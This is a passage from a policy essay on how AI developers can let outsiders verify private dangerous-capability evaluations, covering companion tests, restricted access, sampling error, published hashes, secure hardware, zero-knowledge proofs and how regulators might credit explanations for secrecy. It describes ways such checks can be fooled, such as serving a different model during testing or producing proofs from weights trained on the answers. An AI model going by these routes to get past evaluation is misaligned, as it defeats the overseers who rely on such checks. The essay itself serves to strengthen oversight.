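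**Qualified reviewers are scarce.** CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups. METR now works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the public's view of both companies. Of the eight people who wrote the STREAM standard, two worked at METR and two at SecureBio, and both organisations could be asked to sign attestations under it. Their experience probably made the standard more practical, but readers should know about this overlap too.

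An expert reviewer can confirm a score without being able to say what the model will do outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings.

Evaluators who work for several companies also create a risk of leaks. Anthropic gives this as a reason for not sharing its model architecture with METR, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Such barriers protect secrets but leave fewer of the small number of experts available for each project.

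Developers could make better use of scarce reviewers by matching each one to the claim being checked. A biologist without experience of AI evaluation could check that the protocol questions fit their description and that the answer key is right. Specialists in AI evaluation would then have more time for the tests a developer uses to decide whether to release a model.

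## Letting outsiders rerun a test without publishing it

Someone outside the company has to rerun the test, or a close substitute, to confirm the score and not just its description. Developers can arrange this while keeping the questions secret. The methods range from providing a second, harmless set of questions to producing cryptographic proofs, which take dozens of times as much computing as the test itself.

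The outside evaluator may also have information to hide. Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator may need to know the exact model version, which the developer keeps secret. The developer may want to monitor the evaluator's queries to make sure they stay within agreed limits, which would reveal the evaluator's questions. Rerunning a developer's own test is easier, because the developer already knows the questions.

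| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it proves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public companion test | Harmless questions of similar form | A score anyone can repeat | The private score, but only as far as the two tests track each other | Writing a second test and running both on several models |
| Restricted access | The private items, the tested model version and an agreement | An outsider's score on the same items | That the result repeats, within a margin of error | Staff time, security and perhaps a later release |
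| Third-party test | A secret test and access to each developer's model | Comparable scores | How each model did on questions its developer did not choose | Funding for the test holder, and some exposure of the questions |
| Published hash | The file of test items | A short code | That nobody changed the file afterwards | Almost nothing |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted model, items and test program | A score with the chip's signature | That this program got this score from these files, if the chip is sound | Special hardware and set-up |
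| Zero-knowledge proof | Fixed model weights and a prompt | A reply and a proof | That those weights produced the reply | Roughly 40 to 90 times the computing of an ordinary run |

### A public companion test

The company with the laboratory-protocol test could write another 100 questions about harmless procedures, such as growing baker's yeast, and publish them with the same prompt template and grading instructions. Anyone with a customer account could then run them, and the public product is less likely to refuse harmless questions than dangerous ones.

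A companion score is informative only if it tracks the private score. To show that it does, the developer can run both tests on a range of models and fit a line:

private score = a + b × companion score

It should then publish the line and how far the models typically fall from it. Suppose a is 3 points, b is 1 and the typical distance (the standard deviation of the errors) is 4 points. An outsider who measures 59% on the companion test would predict 62% on the private one, give or take about 8 points, or more if the line was fitted to only a few models. A reported private score of 66% falls within that range, but a score of 80% would need explaining. Publishing only the correlation would be less useful, because almost any two tests correlate when the models range from very weak to very strong.

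Outsiders still have to trust the private scores used to fit the line, unless a government institute or another independent party has run both tests on some of the models. The relationship can also fail to hold for a new model. If a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data, the model may do well on yeast and badly on pathogens. A model with special training on pathogens could look harmless on the companion test, which is the more worrying error for safety. Once the companion is public, models may train on it, so the developer has to replace it from time to time and fit the line again.

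If the private questions are harmless, the developer can instead publish a random sample of them. The published and unpublished questions then differ in difficulty only by chance, so no line is needed to relate scores on one set to scores on the other.

### Restricted access to the model and the items

A developer can also let a few outsiders run the original questions under a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities:

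| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, including from versions without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | Assertions about the tests, including any conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, choice of sampling method and the probabilities of output words | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
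| AL3 | Also the model's internal activations and gradients | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels mainly for evaluators who bring their own tests. To rerun a developer's question set, an outsider needs only the model access in AL1, because the test just sends prompts and stores replies. But AL1 provides far too little information for a rerun, and even AL3 does not expressly include a capability test's items, although full transcripts would reveal many of them. A sensible agreement for a rerun would therefore combine AL1 access to the model with complete information about one test. Charnock and colleagues allow such combinations, and this one would keep the model's internal workings secret.

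The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. A rerun should take less time than a new evaluation, since the questions and the grader already exist, but the outsider still needs time to investigate any mismatch with the original results. A longer review also gives the developer more time to change the model, so the version released may differ from the one tested.

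The main burdens on the developer are security and staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of which files evaluators open, and on-site rooms for reading sensitive documents. They also suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the evaluation. Some of this work is the same whether the outsider reruns one test or ten, so a company that expects several reruns should not have to negotiate each one from scratch.

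### How much a rerun of some of the items can show

Suppose a developer reports 62% on 300 private items and lets an outsider rerun 60 of them, chosen at random. It might limit the number because every item it shows could leak, or because an expert needs an hour to mark each reply. If each item has a fixed mark, the standard error of the outsider's score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

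Here p is the reported score, n the number of items in the sample and N the number in the whole test. The second factor is the finite-population correction. It reduces the error because the sample is a large part of the test, and it falls to zero if the outsider runs every item. For this example:

SE = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 60) × √(240 / 299) = 0.063 × 0.896 = 0.056

The standard error is 5.6 percentage points, so if the developer's figure is right, about 95% of samples will score within 11 points of it. The outsider would question the result only if the sample scored below 51% or above 73%. If the true score were 50%, and the developer had therefore exaggerated by 12 points, the sample would still score inside that range more than four times in ten.

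| Items rerun, out of 300 | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.6 points | 11.0 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 7.8 points |
| 165 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |

The outsider needs about 165 items, more than half the test, to get the margin down to 5 points. For an automated question set, it makes more sense to run all 300 on the developer's computers, with a program that reports the score without displaying the questions. Any remaining difference should then come from variation between runs. Sampling is more useful for tests that are expensive to run or mark.

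A sample of 60 is much better at catching altered marks than at checking the average, provided the developer hands over its stored replies and original marks for those items. Suppose the developer gave credit for 30 wrong answers, which raised its score by 10 points. A random sample of 60 would contain about six of them, with less than a one in 1,000 chance of containing none. The outsider can find these errors by marking the stored replies again. If it also runs the model again, some marks will differ even if the developer altered nothing, because replies vary. The developer must not be able to edit its marks after learning which items the outsider has picked.

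### A test that a third party holds

Instead of opening its own test to outsiders, a developer can submit its model to a test that an independent organisation keeps secret and runs on every company's models. ARC Prize and Epoch AI already do roughly this. The developer cannot choose easy questions, and readers can compare models run on the same test with the same scaffold. But this doesn't check the developer's 62%, because the questions are different. A third party could check that figure only if the developer gave it the original test.

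The questions can still leak to the developer. Outside evaluators usually reach a commercial model through an interface on the developer's servers, so the developer can record every question. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, describes this as relying on a trusted model owner. Some companies offer not to retain data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. They say the risk of a leak is why OpenAI's o3 was tested on the ARC-AGI benchmark's "semi-private" test and not its fully private one. A neutral intermediary could see both the model and the questions and tell each side only what it needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

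The developer could also serve a different version of the model during the test from the one it releases. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the car's emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. To check for a switch, the third party can repeat part of the test through ordinary customer accounts after release and compare the results.

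Keeping the developer at a distance can also make the test less effective. After ARC (now METR), an outside group, audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers could give evaluators more access and information instead of helping to run the test. Evaluators would then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but their results would be more independent.

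Someone also has to pay the third party. Because these evaluations are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part. A law could require developers to take part, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written requirement might endanger the models' security.

### A hash published before testing

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different code, and nobody can realistically construct a second file with the same code. A developer can use one as follows:

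1. It puts the test items in a file, adds some random text and calculates the hash.
2. It publishes the hash with a date, then runs the test.
3. It later shows the file to a checker, or to everyone once the test retires.
4. The checker calculates the hash again. If it matches, the file is the one that existed on that date.

Short questions are easy to guess, and without the random text, someone who guessed one could confirm it by calculating its hash. If the outsider will check only a sample, the developer can hash each item separately and combine the hashes into one published code, using a structure called a Merkle tree. It can then reveal 60 items and prove that they belong to the original 300 without revealing the other 240. After the test, it can do the same with the stored replies and marks, as long as it publishes their code before the outsider picks the sample.

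Calculating a hash takes seconds, but the developer has to keep the exact file, because even saving it in a different format can change the hash. If the developer finds a faulty question after testing, it can correct the file, publish a new hash and explain the change.

A matching hash proves only that the test items have not changed since the developer published the hash. The developer may have already run the test by then, or trained the model on the items. It could also publish hashes for five tests and later reveal only the test with the most convenient result. A public register could make this harder if the developer had to account for every hash it entered.

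A hash is more useful if it also covers the plan for the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice for evaluators to document and approve their experiments, and to draft the results report, before setting up the model. A developer could hash this plan together with its prompts, grading instructions and danger threshold. A checker would then notice if the developer had raised the threshold after seeing the score.

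### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, that encrypts the data it is working on so that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read it. The chip can also sign a record of which program it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using such hardware for AI safety tests. The developer loads its model, the auditor loads the test items and the test program, and the hardware runs the test. The result then goes to a public registry with the chip's signature. The paper's prototype ran typical benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

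This approach comes closest to solving the mutual privacy problem, because neither side has to reveal its secrets. Both can inspect the program in advance to check that it outputs only the score. A developer can also use the method for its own private test, to convince the public that a fixed model and a fixed set of questions produced the 62%. If it has published hashes of both files, the signed record can refer to them.

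Outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that they have to trust, among other things, the manufacturer's secret keys and its protection against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Song adds that the method depends on particular graphics processors and does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. A company that serves its model on those chips would have to move it to other hardware for the test, which could slightly change the model's replies.

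The available trials are also modest compared with the evaluations that matter most. Bucknall and colleagues describe an earlier pilot that could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and think that privacy-preserving tools in general need to be more efficient and less burdensome before companies can use them reliably at scale. An agent that works for hours with internet access is much harder to isolate than a list of questions.

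### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, which here is the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that commits it to one set of weights, much as a hash identifies one version of a file. It then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights gave a particular reply to a particular prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applies this idea to benchmark scores. Its method hides the weights but reveals the general type of model.

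To also keep the questions secret from the public, the proof would have to treat them as hidden inputs that match a published hash and cover the scoring of the answers. This is possible in principle, but recent systems for language models mostly prove that the model gave a particular reply to a prompt the checker already knows. For now, they suit a checker who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

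Proofs used to be far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas newer systems can cover a long text at once. *ZKTorch* (2025) and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) report proof times for versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures an older system, zkLLM, on a larger model. The biggest recent advances are in Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

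| System | Model | Reported time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ZKTorch* | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 599 seconds | Very small model |
| System in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large | 104 to 526 seconds for 16 tokens | Very short text; time excludes preparation and checking |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds, plus 2.4 to check | Does not fix the exact arithmetic of the model in use |
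| Solberg's Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Does not keep the weights secret |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second | Texts of 1,024 tokens; by default each proof checks only one token |
| Song's FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | Checks only a sample of the computation |

The times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of text, so they do not form a clean trend. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves randomly chosen layers of a model, also reached 70 billion parameters, but in a single run.

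At Solberg's reported speed and price, proving the 300-item test on the Qwen2.5 model would take less than eight hours on one graphics processor and cost about $19, if each question and reply came to 4,096 tokens. That is cheap enough for a routine check, but Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal secret weights, and a developer that asked each of 300 questions ten times would produce 3,000 proofs in one evaluation.

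FlashProve does hide the weights. Its one-token limit matters little for a multiple-choice test in which the model answers immediately with a letter. At 111 tokens a second, 300 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 46 minutes. But current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and proving only the last letter would leave that reasoning unchecked. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

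Song also objects that these systems prove the output of a specially simplified model that calculates with whole numbers, not of the model customers use. In Solberg's own measurements, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 would produce a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. However, its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test. The second comparison is more relevant to a test score, and a gap of 1.7 points is much smaller than the error from rerunning 60 items. Over a task with many steps, though, small differences could lead the two versions to quite different results.

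Song's alternative proves that the real model carried out randomly chosen parts of the computation. He designed it to catch companies that substitute a cheaper model. At its default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Tightening the limit to 10% would multiply the cost by about 6.6. The design also does not protect against small changes made to the output after an honest run. That is acceptable for its original purpose but a serious weakness for proving a test score, since changing one letter can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

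Even a complete proof does not cover the whole evaluation. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), which concerns proofs made with computationally trivial weights, explains that a checker accepts a proof if some set of weights matches the commitment and produces the output. The developer could have trained those weights on the answers, or may never offer that model to customers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* would address the risk that customers get a different model by checking the same commitment when they use it. A proof of what the model wrote also does not prove what tools and scaffolds, such as a website or other software, sent back to it. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, while Epoch AI allows a million for each FrontierMath problem, so proofs are currently practical for short questions but not for long agentic tests.

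### Whether the test measures the right thing

A rerun can confirm the 62% score exactly and still leave readers with a false impression of the model. Suppose the 300 questions test familiarity with textbook wording, but the developer says they measure whether the model could help a novice in a laboratory. Outsiders with restricted access would reproduce the score, a hash would show that the questions had not changed, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm every reply. None of this would show that a model that scores 62% is more helpful in a laboratory than one that scores 40%.

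This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define that concept precisely, justify their choice of tasks, compare the test with others on the same subject and, where possible, inspect the test items by hand. A developer can publish its definition and reasoning even if the items are secret, but somebody with the right expertise still has to read the items. *TRUCE* likewise recognises that outsiders need some way to audit the quality of private benchmark questions they cannot see. For the laboratory test, the strongest evidence would come from comparing scores with the results of human uplift studies in a real laboratory, rather than from a rerun.

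## What an acceptable explanation would contain, and how a regime could treat it

A developer that cannot let outsiders repeat an evaluation can still tell them what is missing, why it is missing and who has checked it. No current law or standard requires all of this, but most of the pieces exist separately. The fullest proposal comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference. The proposal covers papers that claim an advanced model is below a danger threshold, adequately protected or suitable for release. Researchers would list each such claim with the materials needed to check it, then choose one of three levels of disclosure:

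- **Public:** they release enough for anyone to rerun the test. This is the default.
- **Controlled:** a confidential panel or approved auditors see the sensitive material, and the public gets a summary with reasons for the redactions.
- **Restricted:** even confidential review is not feasible. The researchers explain why and may mention the result as context, but not as proof that a model is safe to release.

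### Six requirements

**The developer names each component it withholds.** The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already requires developers to describe the "character" of a redaction. Vishwarupe and colleagues go further with a checklist that covers whether the researchers have supplied the prompts, the grading instructions and the exact model version.

**It states the specific harm that publication would do.** SB 53 requires a justification, but a developer that cites only "public safety" has given a purpose without identifying a harm. Reuel and colleagues want evaluators to explain how they balance transparency against security, privacy and misuse, but a company could meet that request with a general policy. In a useful explanation, the developer would specify who could use the material and what it would help them do. Neither source requires this much detail, so this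 part of the requirement is an inference. If publishing the full reason would be dangerous, the developer can give the public a shorter version and the rest to a reviewer.

**An acceptable explanation shows that the developer could not withhold less.** SB 53 permits only "necessary" redactions. In the NeurIPS proposal, researchers who choose the restricted level must explain why neither public release nor confidential review is possible, and the panel can move material to the public level if it is not sensitive enough. For a question set, the developer would have to explain why it cannot publish the harmless questions or redacted versions of the dangerous ones.

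**It publishes everything else.** McCaslin and colleagues show how much can remain after a redaction. In their made-up sample question about modifying a pathogen, they redact the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps. They still give the four things an answer must cover, the approximate length of the hidden steps (600 words) and the question's difficulty (54th percentile of the test), so readers can judge how hard the task is without learning how to do it.

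"Everything else" should include other runs of the test. Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators whether they tested earlier model versions without reporting the results, and how they handle the "file-drawer" risk that unwelcome results go unpublished.

**It offers a substitute check.** The STREAM standard uses attestations, and Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the panel publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with any caveats about specific claims. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more detailed report that covers the assessors' methods, evidence and unresolved questions, and any limits on their access or independence. This takes more work and could expose weaknesses or trade secrets.

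**It sets a review date.** On that date, the developer would either renew each reason for secrecy or publish the material. None of the AI laws and standards described so far puts an expiry date on an explanation, so this requirement is inferred from other fields, such as the ten-year limit on most secrecy claims for chemicals. Staufer and colleagues ask auditors to state what would make their findings obsolete, for example heavy fine-tuning or a new use of the model. Reasons for secrecy expire at different times. The risk of contamination ends when the developer retires the test, whereas a recipe for a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

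### An invented example

Suppose the company's laboratory-protocol test has 60 questions about ordinary laboratory work and 40 about dangerous pathogens. The model scores 62%, which the company says is below its threshold for concern. The company, the test and both explanations below are invented.

A weak explanation might read:

> Our biology evaluation contains sensitive and proprietary material. To prevent misuse and protect the integrity of our testing, we cannot release further details, so outsiders cannot reproduce the evaluation.

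A strong one might read:

> We withhold 80 of the 100 questions, with their answers and the model's replies. Forty concern dangerous pathogens. Their answers correct mistakes that would stop a novice from growing those pathogens, and the corrections would work even if we removed the pathogens' names. The other 40 are harmless, but we withhold them so that we can test future models on questions they have not seen. We publish the remaining 20 harmless questions, chosen at random from all 60, with our prompts, settings, scaffold and grading instructions. We tested version B7 without safeguards, and it scored 65% on the harmless questions and 57.5% on the pathogen questions. We set our threshold of 75% before testing. The only other version we tested, B5, scored 58%. A government institute reran all 100 questions on B7 and got 60%, within the three-point margin we had agreed in advance, and we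 attach its statement. We will review these reasons by 1 October 2027, and will publish the withheld harmless questions sooner if we retire the test.

| Requirement | Weak explanation | Strong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Names each component | No. "Further details" could mean anything | Yes. Eighty questions, their answers and the replies |
| States the specific harm | No. It mentions misuse, trade secrets and test integrity without linking any of them to a component | Yes. Help for novices in one case, contamination in the other |
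| Shows that withholding less would not do | No | Mostly. It explains why removing names would fail, but not why 20 published questions is the right number |
| Publishes the rest | No | Yes, including the result for the earlier version |
| Offers a substitute check | No | Yes, a full rerun by an institute |
| Sets a review date | No | Yes |

A reader can conclude from the weak explanation only that the company reports a score of 62% and considers it low. The company may have tested a version that refused half the questions, or chosen its threshold after seeing the score. The explanation does not show that the company is hiding something, since a careless writer could describe a sound test in the same two sentences.

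The strong explanation lets a reader conclude that an outside body got nearly the same score using the same questions and model version. A biologist could also use the published material to write a comparable test. The 20 published questions mainly show what the test is like. They are a poor check on the score, because if the true score on the 60 harmless questions is 65%, the score on a random 20 of them could easily differ from it by 17 points.

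Even the strong explanation does not prove that the model is safe. If the 100 questions are a sample of all the questions the company might have asked, the margin of error is almost 10 points either way, so the top of the range is about 72%, just below the threshold. The threshold could also be too high, or the questions could be a poor measure of practical help.

Grading errors could matter too. Vishwarupe and colleagues invent a similar case, with 2,400 prompts about weapons of mass destruction. Their imaginary panel finds the safety claim "adequately supported", although the automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample and the researchers had not allowed for this when comparing the score with the threshold. That finding seems generous, because if the grader in the protocol test wrongly failed 8% of all answers, the true score would be 70%, and the margin of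 error would extend past 75%. A regime should therefore ask reviewers whether their caveats could change the conclusion.

### Five ways to respond

An index, regulator or conference can give an explanation the same credit as publication, partial credit, or no credit.

| Response | Who gains | How developers could game it | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | Any developer that prefers not to publish | Reuse a stock sentence | Almost none |
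| No credit | Developers whose tests are safe to publish | Report only easy public tests | Low |
| A separately recorded category | Readers, and developers with good reasons | Seek a respectable label for a weak reason | Staff time to classify each case |
| Credit only with a substitute check | Developers willing to show the material to someone | Choose a lenient reviewer or a narrow question | High, because experts must examine each case |
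| A bar on using the result for a safety claim | People who rely on safety claims | Print the score beside the threshold and let readers draw the conclusion | Moderate, because someone must police the wording |

**Equal credit** for an explanation was possible in the 2023 transparency index. McCaslin and colleagues use it in a milder form, for work that a developer did not do. For example, a developer can earn full credit for explaining why it did not compare its automated grader with human experts. The reader then knows there was no comparison and can trust the grader less.

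The 2025 index gave **no credit** for most withheld information, even when the company gave a reason. Under this approach, scorers don't have to judge motives, and companies can't earn a point by explaining themselves. But a developer that withholds information because of a real hazard scores the same as one that ignored the question, so it has no reason to write more than a sentence.

Partial credit can reduce this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 50% for third-party replication, because the company promised to publish key materials but did not require anyone to replicate its results. Under a scheme like this, a company that must keep its test questions secret can still earn credit by releasing its prompts and settings.

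**A separate category** would show readers which kind of evidence they have. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose the labels "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" and "Restricted Claim". They borrow the idea from the Association for Computing Machinery, whose badges for research papers distinguish available materials from reviewed ones. Filling in the checklist would take minutes for most papers and several hours for one with many safety claims.

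Readers may ignore the labels, as most British investors apparently ignored the difference between a specific explanation and a stock phrase. An index would also lose the information in the labels if it converted them back into points. It could instead publish two totals for each company, one for evaluations anyone can repeat and one for those an independent party has checked.

The STREAM standard gives **credit only with a substitute check** when information is sensitive, and the NeurIPS proposal does the same at its controlled level. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a panel of five to seven people would need 40 to 60 hours in total for each paper. If each private test took as long as a paper, a model report with 20 of them would take 800 to 1,200 hours, roughly half a working year for one expert. The total could be lower, because related tests would probably share some of the work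 and the proposal lets a single reviewer handle material that is confidential but not hazardous.

The proposal also addresses lenient reviewers. Senior conference organisers, not the researchers, would choose which institution hosts the review, and panel members could not have had funding from a leading AI company in the previous two years. These rules would shrink an already small pool of experts. The proposal is inconsistent about who is in that pool, because its main text limits the panel to academics and staff of government institutes, while an appendix also admits evaluation organisations such as METR.

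Vishwarupe and colleagues use the restricted level to mean **a bar on safety claims**. A company could still say that it ran a secret test, but could not cite the result to show that its model is below a threshold. Researchers who refused to accept a weaker claim would get the "Restricted Claim" label, and a paper that claimed the controlled level in bad faith could face rejection. Such penalties matter because without them a developer loses nothing by trying a false excuse.

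The proposal's bar on restricted evidence is too broad. It treats such evidence as insufficient for "threshold-crossing" claims, which seem to include claims that a model has become dangerous. If a company's most secret test suggests that its model can help build a weapon, the company should say so and act on it, even if nobody else can check the result. The bar should therefore apply only to reassuring claims. This distinction is an inference from the rule's purpose, and it would also remove a temptation to treat bad news as unproven.

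### The case against a strict rule

A rule that rewards only public tests could make safety evaluations worse. It would encourage developers to use well-known benchmarks that models may have memorised, as Astra seems to have done with some of the browser flaws in ExploitBench. It would also encourage them to replace questions about pathogens with questions about yeast. Outsiders could then repeat every test in the model report but learn little about how dangerous the model is.

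Strictness could also discourage companies from testing for risks at all. If a private test earns no credit and may embarrass the company, the easiest choice is not to run it. This is an inference from the incentives; no one has measured the effect here. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider a related objection, that companies would stop submitting papers and publish elsewhere. They reply that companies already combine public reports, redactions and private sharing, and that readers can learn something about a company's claim if the company cannot satisfy even a confidential panel.

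That answer works for companies that want the prestige of a scientific conference. It is less convincing for a model report that a company publishes on its own website, because no one else has to approve it. If a law requires the test itself, as the EU's AI Act does for the most capable models, companies have less room to avoid the rule by testing less. They could still pick an easier test, so the regime would also have to judge whether the test suits the risk.

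Compliance could be hardest for small developers. A large company can assign staff to prepare files for reviewers, whereas a start-up may have one person doing all its evaluations. In July 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly limited SB 53's definition of a large developer to companies with revenue above $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, according to the Assembly, legislators had responded to opposition to the bill by raising the threshold to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

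Those later changes show a risk in the argument, because dropping the audits also relieved the largest companies, which could best afford them. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to danger, and the California Legislature acknowledges in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future. Vishwarupe and colleagues would cover any paper that tests for abilities such as weapons assistance or autonomous hacking, however little computing power the model used. ISED Canada similarly recommends matching disclosure to a system's potential impact and risk.

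A regime can reduce the burden on small companies without exempting them from everything. Listing prompts, settings and the number of tries takes little work if the developer records them during the test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. The outside check is the expensive part, and a regulator could pay for it when a small company's model poses a serious risk.

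ISED Canada is also concerned that overly rigid reporting may encourage gaming or limit innovation. For instance, a form designed for question sets may work poorly for a red-teaming exercise. Developers should be able to propose a different substitute check if they explain why the usual one does not suit the test.

### The case against a lenient rule

The strongest argument for strict rules is that lenient ones reward the wrong companies. If developers get the same credit with or without an outside review, weak tests are harder to tell from sound ones, and honest developers have less reason to pay for a review that their competitors can skip.

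Companies in other industries have concealed evidence of danger when they controlled what the public could see. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and tobacco companies, which funded flawed research to present smoking as safe. These cases are extreme and do not show that AI companies behave the same way, but they do show why a company's confidence in its own product cannot replace a check.

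Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion" in AI, in which the claims with the most serious consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. They rate ordinary image-recognition results as highly reproducible and developers' conclusions about large-scale risks as almost impossible to trace to a method. These ratings are their own judgement, based partly on transparency indexes, not a count of failed reruns. Some of the pattern is unavoidable, because publishing a test of weapons knowledge is more dangerous than publishing a set of animal photographs. That danger justifies withholding the test questions from the public, but not from every outsider.

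A lenient regime can fail even when a developer brings in outside reviewers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes publication terms that let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of an assessment's scope and terms. Under such terms, a company could truthfully report that independent experts had examined its evaluation while withholding the information readers needed to judge the conclusion. After a joint assessment with several companies, METR called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should get to see. Any credit a regime gives for outside review should depend on what the reviewer was free to publish.

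### Marketing claims and tests for dangerous capabilities

If the same company advertises that its model solves 90% of a set of programming problems, it should have less freedom to keep that test private than its pathogen questions. Publishing the programming problems is unlikely to help anyone cause serious harm, and the company chose the result to attract customers. It could at least publish its settings and a sample of the problems.

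Yet the consequences of an unchecked advertisement are usually milder. Customers can try the product on their own code and stop paying if it disappoints them, but people at risk from a biological attack have no such check on the pathogen test. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their rules exclude plain benchmark results and cover a score only if the paper uses it to argue for releasing a model, to place the model above or below a danger threshold, or to show that its protections are adequate.

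A regime has to decide separately how much a developer may hide from the public and whether someone independent must check what is hidden. For marketing claims, it could accept few reasons for secrecy but respond to a poor explanation with only a visible label and no credit. For tests of dangerous capabilities, it could accept more secrecy but require an outside check before the developer uses the result to reassure anyone.

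The same score can be used both to market a model and to argue that it is safe. A company might advertise its model's skill at finding software flaws, then argue in its model report that the model is not skilled enough to be dangerous. The stricter checking requirement should apply as soon as the company makes the safety argument. If it gives customers a score from its best scaffold but bases the safety claim on a lower score from a simpler scaffold, it should report both scores together and explain the difference.
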